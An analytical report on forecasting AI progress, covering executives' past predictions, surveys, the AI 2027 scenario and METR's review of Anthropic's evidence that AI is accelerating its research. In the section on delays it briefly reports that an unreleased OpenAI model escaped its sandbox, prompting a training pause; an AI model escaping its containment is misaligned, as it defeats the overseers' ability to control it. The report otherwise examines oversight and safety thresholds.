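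Pretraining at OpenAI began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation for the speed of the recovery. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, but its researchers kept finding improvements and it kept receiving chips. Once it fixed the problem, with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and then train several larger models in quick succession. Gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to improve on it. If it is right, part of the sevenfold acceleration comes from catching up and won't last. It would also mean that forecasters were wrong to take Orion as proof that pretraining had stopped working, because the trouble was a technical problem at OpenAI.

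Changes in reinforcement learning have been just as hard to see from outside. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on a public capability index in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody could have dated either change from the number of chips each company had. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply scaled up the same kind of training later.

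### Delays and shelved models

A postponed training run is weak evidence that AGI is far away, just as an announced run is weak evidence that it is close. Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the median delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. Both can be right, since a company may lose its lead in six weeks without much change in what AI can do by a given year.

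The figure is so small because almost everything except the run continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their algorithms, and the January run will use whatever they find. At the growth rates assumed above, six weeks adds about 14% to algorithmic efficiency and, with new chips, about 31% to effective compute. The delayed model should therefore be better than the one it replaces. In the meantime, Anthropic can use the chips for experiments or for more reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further post-training to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher.

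The company does lose several weeks in which its researchers could have used the better model. Lifland and his colleagues think their forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay.

A shorter wait could matter more if it applied to every model. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland projected that repeating this wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not independently confirm each other. In Gould and Bostock's analysis, even a 60-day wait has a limited effect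 because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly worse.

The reason for a delay matters more than its length. Orion was late because the training runs disappointed OpenAI, which was a reason to expect less from the next large run. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, which doesn't suggest that its next run would disappoint. Outsiders can't easily check such explanations. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan's charts, published a few days later, included an unreleased model from November that was markedly stronger than Claude Fable 5.2. That fits the reader's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a company with a new model to work on can still postpone the next one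 for safety.

OpenAI's slowdown had less visible effect than its announcement suggested. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra the next month. A developer usually has several models between pretraining and release, so a pause in training may not affect its products for months.

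OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to do so in October but shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model existed by late September and OpenAI's researchers could test it, but the public got nothing newer than GPT-6 Astra until GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Kaplan's charts also show unreleased Anthropic models from August and September.

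Forecasters who date an ability by the first public model that has it will always be somewhat late, by a varying amount. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If other developers follow, a trend line through release dates will flatten even if companies' internal models are improving as fast as before.

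## How accurate past predictions have been

An outsider who can't infer a date for AGI from a developer's chips can still check whether the developer's earlier predictions came true. Applying Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how often an eager developer gives an early date that turns out to be wrong, and past predictions are the best evidence for it. They are harder to judge than they look, because executives worded most of the famous ones so loosely that people still argue about whether they failed.

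### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires its exact wording, a probability, a deadline and someone to judge the result. Most predictions by executives lack at least one of these.

The wording of predictions changes as people repeat them. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that Amodei only said in March 2025 that "we may be in a world where" AI was writing essentially all code within a year, though many remember him predicting it outright. In the same interview he was firmer about a nearer date, saying that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months". He gave no probability, so Greenblatt inferred one by taking the middle of the range, 4.5 months, as Amodei's median, which suggests roughly a 65% chance within six months.

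Naming a judge can make even a vague question answerable. The 2022 forecasting tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who may turn out to be an odd judge, would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%, according to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

A common way to score two forecasters is to compare the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If Amodei meant there was a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, he gave a 35% chance that it would not. A rival who thought Amodei had only a 25% chance of being right would have given that outcome 75%, or 2.1 times as much. Each doubling counts as one bit, so the rival would win by 1.1 bits. Greenblatt guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit.

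Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally would now trust the rival only about twice as much. A missed forecast of 50% is even weaker evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 10%. Someone who had trusted them equally should favor the second by 64% to 36% if the event doesn't happen, and the first by 83% to 17% if it does. A bold forecaster therefore loses little credibility from a miss compared with what they gain from a success, which matters for judging Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 when it comes due.

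Scoring a forecast only as right or wrong also leaves out how far off it was. In 2024 Aidan McLau posted online that there was a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, nine months after McLau's deadline. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054.

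### Why famous misses are a biased sample

People remember failed predictions better than successful ones. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 predictions, each with 70% confidence, and 14 come true and 6 fail. If journalists revisit all 6 failures but only 2 of the successes, readers will think the forecaster is right a quarter of the time.

Bold predictions also attract more attention. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and marked only one correct outright. It came from a skeptic, Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks he and Miles Brundage had set. Most of the others expected too much of AI. Taylor warned that notable predictions about the near future tend to come from people who expect AI to be impressive soon, so the collection can't show what a typical forecaster believed.

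Deadlines also bias the sample. At the end of 2026, only the earliest predictions of AGI can have proved too early, because the later dates have not yet passed. A prediction of AGI for 2060 may be much less accurate, but nobody can know that until AGI arrives.

### What five executives predicted

The table lists statements by Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Legg and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival developer xAI. Most of the quotations come from Taylor's collection. Legg gave his 2011 figures in an online interview, and Musk made his 2020 remark to the New York Times.

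| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | 2028 (median) | Not yet due |
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2022 | Would be surprised if AGI had not arrived | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
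| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Altman, early 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Mostly missed |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" during President Trump's term | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, "quite likely" in two to three years | 2027–2028 | Not yet due |
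| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Too hedged to score |
| Legg, 2025 | 50% chance of AGI within three years | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that can invent theories such as relativity, in three to five years | 2028–2030 | Not yet due |
| Altman, October 2025 | Intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
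| Altman, October 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Not yet due |

Six of the 15 forecasts have reached their deadlines. Four were wrong, all because they expected too much too soon, one was too hedged to score, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met the sixth. Musk's next deadline is less than four weeks away. He set an extreme standard, and the best models still can't do ordinary work to the level that Epoch AI expects of its staff, so his forecast will almost certainly fail too.

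The four misses in the table are weaker evidence about AGI forecasts than they seem, because only Musk predicted anything like AGI by a date that has already passed. The other executives' forecasts for AGI extend to 2027 or later, so they could all still be right.

### Whether AGI always stays the same distance away

Skeptics often say that AGI, like fusion power, is always the same number of years away. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander calls this Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years in the future. Alexander suggests that forecasters are comfortable with 30 years because nobody will ask them which existing research could succeed by a date that distant, and they will probably have retired before anyone can check.

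In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back decades. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. People often cite the paper for another claim, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace later traced that claim to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, but the finding about the 15-to-25-year range doesn't depend on it.

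To test the charge on newer forecasts, divide the change in the predicted date by the time between the two forecasts:

slide = (new date − old date) ÷ years between forecasts

The slide is 1 if a forecaster always predicts that AGI is the same number of years away, 0 if the predicted date stays the same, and negative if the predicted date keeps moving earlier.

| Forecaster and event | Earlier date | Later date | Slide |
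|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, AI smarter than any human | 2025 (said in 2024) | 2026 (said in 2025) | 1 |
| Published AI researchers, 32 specific milestones | 2016 survey | 2022 survey, typically three years later | 0.5 |
| Legg, 50% chance of AGI | 2028 (said in 2011) | 2028 (said in 2025) | 0 |
| Published AI researchers, every task | 2061 (said in 2016) | 2047 (said in 2023) | −2 |
| Metaculus, stronger AGI question | About 2070 (said in 2020) | 2033 (said in February 2026) | About −6 |

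The charge applies to Musk's last two forecasts but not to Legg, who has kept the same median date as it went from 17 years away to three. Hassabis's record is similar to Legg's. His 2025 forecast was 2028 to 2030, and his October 2026 forecast was late 2028 to late 2029. In early 2026 he was still saying "three to five years", so his date had moved later for a while before he moved it earlier again.

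The largest movements came from people who had expected AGI much later. Metaculus forecasters brought their median date forward by 37 years in about six years, though 80,000 Hours notes that it moved two years later over the year to February 2026. None of this shows that the newer dates are right. Forecasters who expected AGI too late in 2020 can overcorrect. Legg's unchanged date may also prove wrong, in which case he will have held a mistaken forecast for 17 years.

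### Amodei's "90 percent of the code"

Amodei never specified whose code he meant. If he meant all code everywhere, he was far off. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude graded it F. Based on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but even twice the 40% estimate would be below the predicted 90%.

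Some companies had already passed 90%. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that AI tools had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the start-ups it backed in winter 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. AI can do this most easily at a new company with a small, simple product, where there are no years of old code to work around.

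Greenblatt read the prediction charitably, as applying only to Anthropic. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he said that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 90% of all its code, he replied that it was true "on many teams", but "not uniformly". Greenblatt, who had talked to Anthropic employees, concluded that AI was writing about 90% of the merged code on a minority of teams, but perhaps 50% across the company. (Engineers "merge" code when they add it to the shared collection.) He thought the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% if one included every script that someone ran once and threw away.

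So the prediction failed at Anthropic by the usual measure but came close by a looser one. Amodei might reasonably have meant the looser one, but he didn't say so in advance, and Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss troubled Greenblatt more than the miss did. Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple facts about his own company. He did trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models.

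By January 2026 some leading engineers had stopped writing code altogether. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, hadn't written any for more than two months. But Cherny is an enthusiast who runs a coding tool, so he isn't typical. The best company-wide figure is from Anthropic, which reported in mid-2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

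That is still short of 90%, though probably not by much. Anthropic explained that its method misses some of Claude's code, and that other software automatically generated some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude. If such software had produced half of the remaining 20%, Claude would have written 80 of every 90 lines composed by a person or an AI, or 89%.

Amodei's prediction therefore came roughly true at Anthropic around the spring of 2026, about 14 months after he made it. He had allowed at most six months. The timing fits Todd's rule of thumb that a company leader's "six months" means six to eighteen months, and Greenblatt's October 2025 estimate that the prediction would take 9 to 15 months to come true.

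Amodei's forecast was impressive, even though it came true late. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude was writing a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Amodei expected that share to rise enormously within months, and it did within little more than a year. Someone who had dismissed the forecast as hype would have been more wrong than Amodei was.

### Why the share of code misleads

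People may mistake writing 90% of the code for doing 90% of the work. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. Anthropic's employees had recently estimated that Claude was speeding them up by 20% to 40%, according to Redwood Research. Amodei, however, said in October 2025 that teams at Anthropic were roughly ten times more productive, as one might expect if people wrote only one line in ten.

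Both figures can be true of the same office. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours of a 100-hour project writing code and 60 on meetings, design and fixing problems. If AI writes 90% of the code, the engineer has four hours of writing left. Checking the AI's code takes a third of the time the engineer would have needed to write it, or 12 hours. The project now takes 60 + 4 + 12 = 76 hours, so the engineer works about 1.3 times as fast.

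AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as a nicer display for the results of an experiment. Such code raises AI's share of merged code without adding much value, even when it is well written. A company can merge thousands of lines of code for a good tool that saves someone only five minutes. The gain in productivity can therefore be small even at companies that check everything they merge. One reader had expected engineers to be at least four times as productive once AI wrote 90% of the merged code, arguing that the gain could be so small only if the quality of the code had fallen badly.

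Amodei's prediction about AI-generated code is a poor guide to AGI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, forecast that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, a much slower timetable than Amodei's. Yet the two could have agreed completely about how useful AI would be to engineers in 2026.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced OpenAI's two research goals in an October 2025 livestream. He said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Most summaries were less cautious than his words. Bellan (2025), for example, reported in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* that the company was "tracking toward" both goals. "Plausible"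 could mean a 30% chance, while "tracking toward" suggests that the company expected to succeed.

Only OpenAI judged whether it had reached the first goal by September 2026, and Fortune specified that the company had reached it by its own metrics.

OpenAI's published evidence supports a modest version of the claim. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, whereas before June agents had worked less time than people. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of agents' work a day, at the prices customers pay. OpenAI's agents were also succeeding more often at tasks of several lengths than they had in January.

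These figures measure effort better than results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 days measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed approach adds as much to the total as a day spent solving the problem. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose result was uncertain. If agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to check, the published success rates will be too high.

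The case is weakest for the longest tasks. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, but its figure for human intervention covers only tasks of four to eight hours. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful ones, and agents presumably need at least as much help with longer tasks. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents did.

OpenAI probably met the goal on time, since its definition allows human direction. That counts in Altman's favor, because he named a date 11 months ahead for something OpenAI did not yet have. It would count for more if he had described a test in October 2025 and let someone else run it.

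Success at the March 2028 goal could be harder to exaggerate, because an AI that chooses good research questions should produce discoveries that other people can recognize, but it could also be easier, because "legitimate" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI now describes the goal as an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", so it could claim success while people still made the important choices. Outsiders who want to use the result as evidence should ask OpenAI to specify the tasks, how much help is allowed and who will judge the result well before the deadline.

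### Surveys of AI researchers

People who don't work for AI developers have also made many wrong predictions. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked 352 published AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. They correctly predicted 2023 for the essay.

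The next survey suggests that luck played a part in this apparently excellent calibration. In 2022 different researchers answered the same questions, and within a few months AI had reached nine milestones earlier than they predicted and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey, reached five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

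Some of the milestones were already in the past. A program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the researchers predicted that this would happen in 2027. They were too slow on coding as well. Alexander's judges thought AI had learned to write simple Python programs in 2021, and the researchers gave 2025. (80,000 Hours reports their answer as around 2027.)

Alexander's explanation is that the researchers surveyed were choosing a number of years ahead more than a particular date. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50. In 2016 those intervals happened to fit the next few years of progress. By 2022 AI was about to do many of the medium tasks, so the same intervals produced very inaccurate forecasts. There was also almost no correlation between the order in which the researchers expected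 AI to do the tasks and the order in which it did them.

Results since 2023 make even the 2016 survey look less balanced. Its respondents predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents predicted 2037. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, 40 years before the 2016 survey's date and more than ten before the 2022 survey's. Six errors in each direction don't show that a survey was accurate if some errors are a year or two and others are decades.

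### Superforecasters in 2022

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts made forecasts about four AI results that were known by July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's percentages are the chances each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
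| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. If the four results were independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The real lead is smaller, because all four results depended on better language models, and a forecaster who didn't foresee those would be wrong every time. Both groups expected much faster progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

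Hadshar's summary indicates how cautious the superforecasters' failed compute forecasts were by entering them into Cotra's biological anchors model, which uses the human brain to estimate how much compute AI would need to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The forecasts implied about a 3% chance that a developer could afford that much compute by 2030, and 20% by 2050. Cotra's own 2020 inputs had implied 8% and 46%, with the same estimate of the compute needed.

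Part of the problem may be that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, of which 56 concerned AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but by less on the AI questions. Nathan Benaich follows the field closely and can choose what to predict, yet his annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts.

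### *AI 2027* after its first year

The most detailed public forecast did better than any of these. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress had run at 65% of the pace it predicted. At that rate, a change forecast to take 12 months takes about 18. In July, with more data, they reported 75%, which means the same change takes 16 months.

They graded their own work, and the result depends partly on how they averaged the grades. They averaged within categories first so that a category with many predictions wouldn't dominate. A plain average of all the individual predictions would have given 75% in February, and the median was 84%. They used the less flattering figure as their headline, which is some reason to trust their grading.

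The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Investors valued the company at $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted. Compute mostly grew at the predicted pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, but they were very unsure.

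The same measurements can count as a success or a clear miss, depending on which version of the forecast is graded. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, because the curve contained an error.

### Where developers predict better than outsiders

Developers have no obvious advantage in predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI analyzed a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their forecast came within 0.03 of the best 2025 result on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1. It was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and about 13 too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks. Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work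 alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. They could do so by February, at the 50% success rate METR uses. His forecast was good, but anyone could have made much the same one by extending METR's published trend.

Over several years, developers' leaders have predicted AI's progress in coding and mathematics more accurately than academics have. Amodei's date for AI-written code was wrong by less than a year, at least for Anthropic, while researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI was still years away from writing programs it could already write. The comparison is rough because leaders and academics rarely answer the same question. It also favors Amodei, because he could help make his prediction come true at his own company by encouraging engineers to use Claude.

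Developers' forecasts should be most accurate for compute, since they place the orders. But a company can know how many chips it has ordered and still misjudge what it will get from them, as OpenAI did with Orion. Outsiders who follow the industry closely, such as the AI Futures Project, have forecast the growth of compute accurately, to about the precision anyone could check. Superforecasters without close knowledge of the industry were less accurate.

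Executives' least accurate predictions have been about how soon AI would replace or join human workers. Altman wrote in early 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, thinks the industry had good reason for hope, because agents had become very good at programming and it seemed natural that the skill would carry over to other jobs. That year, it mostly didn't. Programmers can check code by running it, but an agent may not be able to detect mistakes in other tasks, such as booking the wrong hotel.

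Outside forecasters, by contrast, underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already at about $6.4 billion. Even if they had started from the correct figure and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Customers were buying AI much faster than forecasters expected, though few were using it to do whole jobs. Executives' claims about demand may therefore be less exaggerated than their claims about jobs.

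Developers can also underestimate their own systems. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". Its models disproved a well-known conjecture in May 2026 and settled several of the most important open problems in mathematics that autumn, more than a year earlier than OpenAI had forecast significant discoveries.

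Only people who named dates that have already passed have a useful record of forecasting AGI itself. Accuracy on short-range forecasts is also a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as people who gave later dates. The 2022 tournament found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on its early questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The next real test for the executives is Anthropic's forecast for early 2027. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher is due in March 2028, and by the end of that year it will be clear whether the median date Legg chose in 2011 was too early.

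## What outside examination of a developer's internal evidence found

Most checks on a developer's claims have to wait for a deadline to pass. But in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and METR used it to directly check the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and within a week forecasters had changed their dates for automated AI research because of it.

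### What METR saw and measured

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores came from unreleased Anthropic models. METR didn't ask to run those models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on records and what staff told it.

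Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR added that it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

The published part of the evidence is mostly about one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

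| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The 95% interval covers only errors in each model's score, so it understates the real uncertainty. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which determines how much gains on very hard tasks count compared with gains on easy ones. When METR varied that assumption, the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't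 establish that the pace doubled. METR's figure of about 2 also depends on evidence that the public has not seen.

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR thought tuning at Anthropic could have inflated its estimate too. Tuning would make the trend look steeper if Anthropic did more of it in 2026 than in 2024, but outsiders have no good way to find out whether it did.

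### Evidence that readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers can't see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models, or details of what might slow progress. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

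METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on redacted material, so the redactions are less damaging than they would be in a company's own publication. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Another group with the same documents might have reached a different figure. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

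In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, since METR's estimate was about 2, while the published scores are consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the unpublished evidence.

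There were other limits on METR's independence. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the examination it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing capacity between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

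METR's record gives some reassurance that it will disagree with a company that has given it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

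### What Anthropic told the public in August

For Anthropic's next risk report, in August, METR had both a public and a private version of the same claim, which outsiders rarely have. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further gains in ability.

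The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public sentence was true on that indicator, by a margin of 0.03. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

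The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at exactly that point. As Cotra summarizes the July 2026 version, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

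In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic changed its wording quickly in the autumn. It filed the amended prospectus, with the words "may imminently meet", the week METR's assessment came out. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold, and the company agreed on 10 November. It could rely on forecasts of future models because the first condition includes the words "or expects".

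Some of the change between August and November was probably real, since Anthropic's models kept improving. But people who assume that developers always exaggerate would have discounted the August statement and been further from the truth than people who took it literally. A company can have reasons to understate whether its AI has crossed a threshold and to overstate how soon powerful AI will arrive, because admitting the first commits it to extra work, while predicting an early date has no downside for it. Anthropic may also have been cautious, given that it privately thought its estimate was too high. Either way, whether to adjust a developer's claim up or down depends on the consequences the claim would have for the developer.

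### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called the guess substantially uncertain. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

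METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. This does not rule out Tadepalli's suspicion that Anthropic gave more computing capacity to experiments. The check that Anthropic dropped might have helped to settle that question.

Another explanation, which nostalgebraist favors, is that Anthropic belatedly got the gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents when OpenAI's pace doubled, because they weren't good enough then. If reasoning had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, one might expect the best models to be improving at four times the original rate by now. But each company has had only one doubling. Epoch AI also found acceleration in three of the four measures of AI progress it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models.

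METR's conclusion is consistent with part of this. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers only to the acceleration as of October 2026. On this account, something else started the faster pace and AI now sustains it. That is possible, but it is awkward to have to take it on trust, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it.

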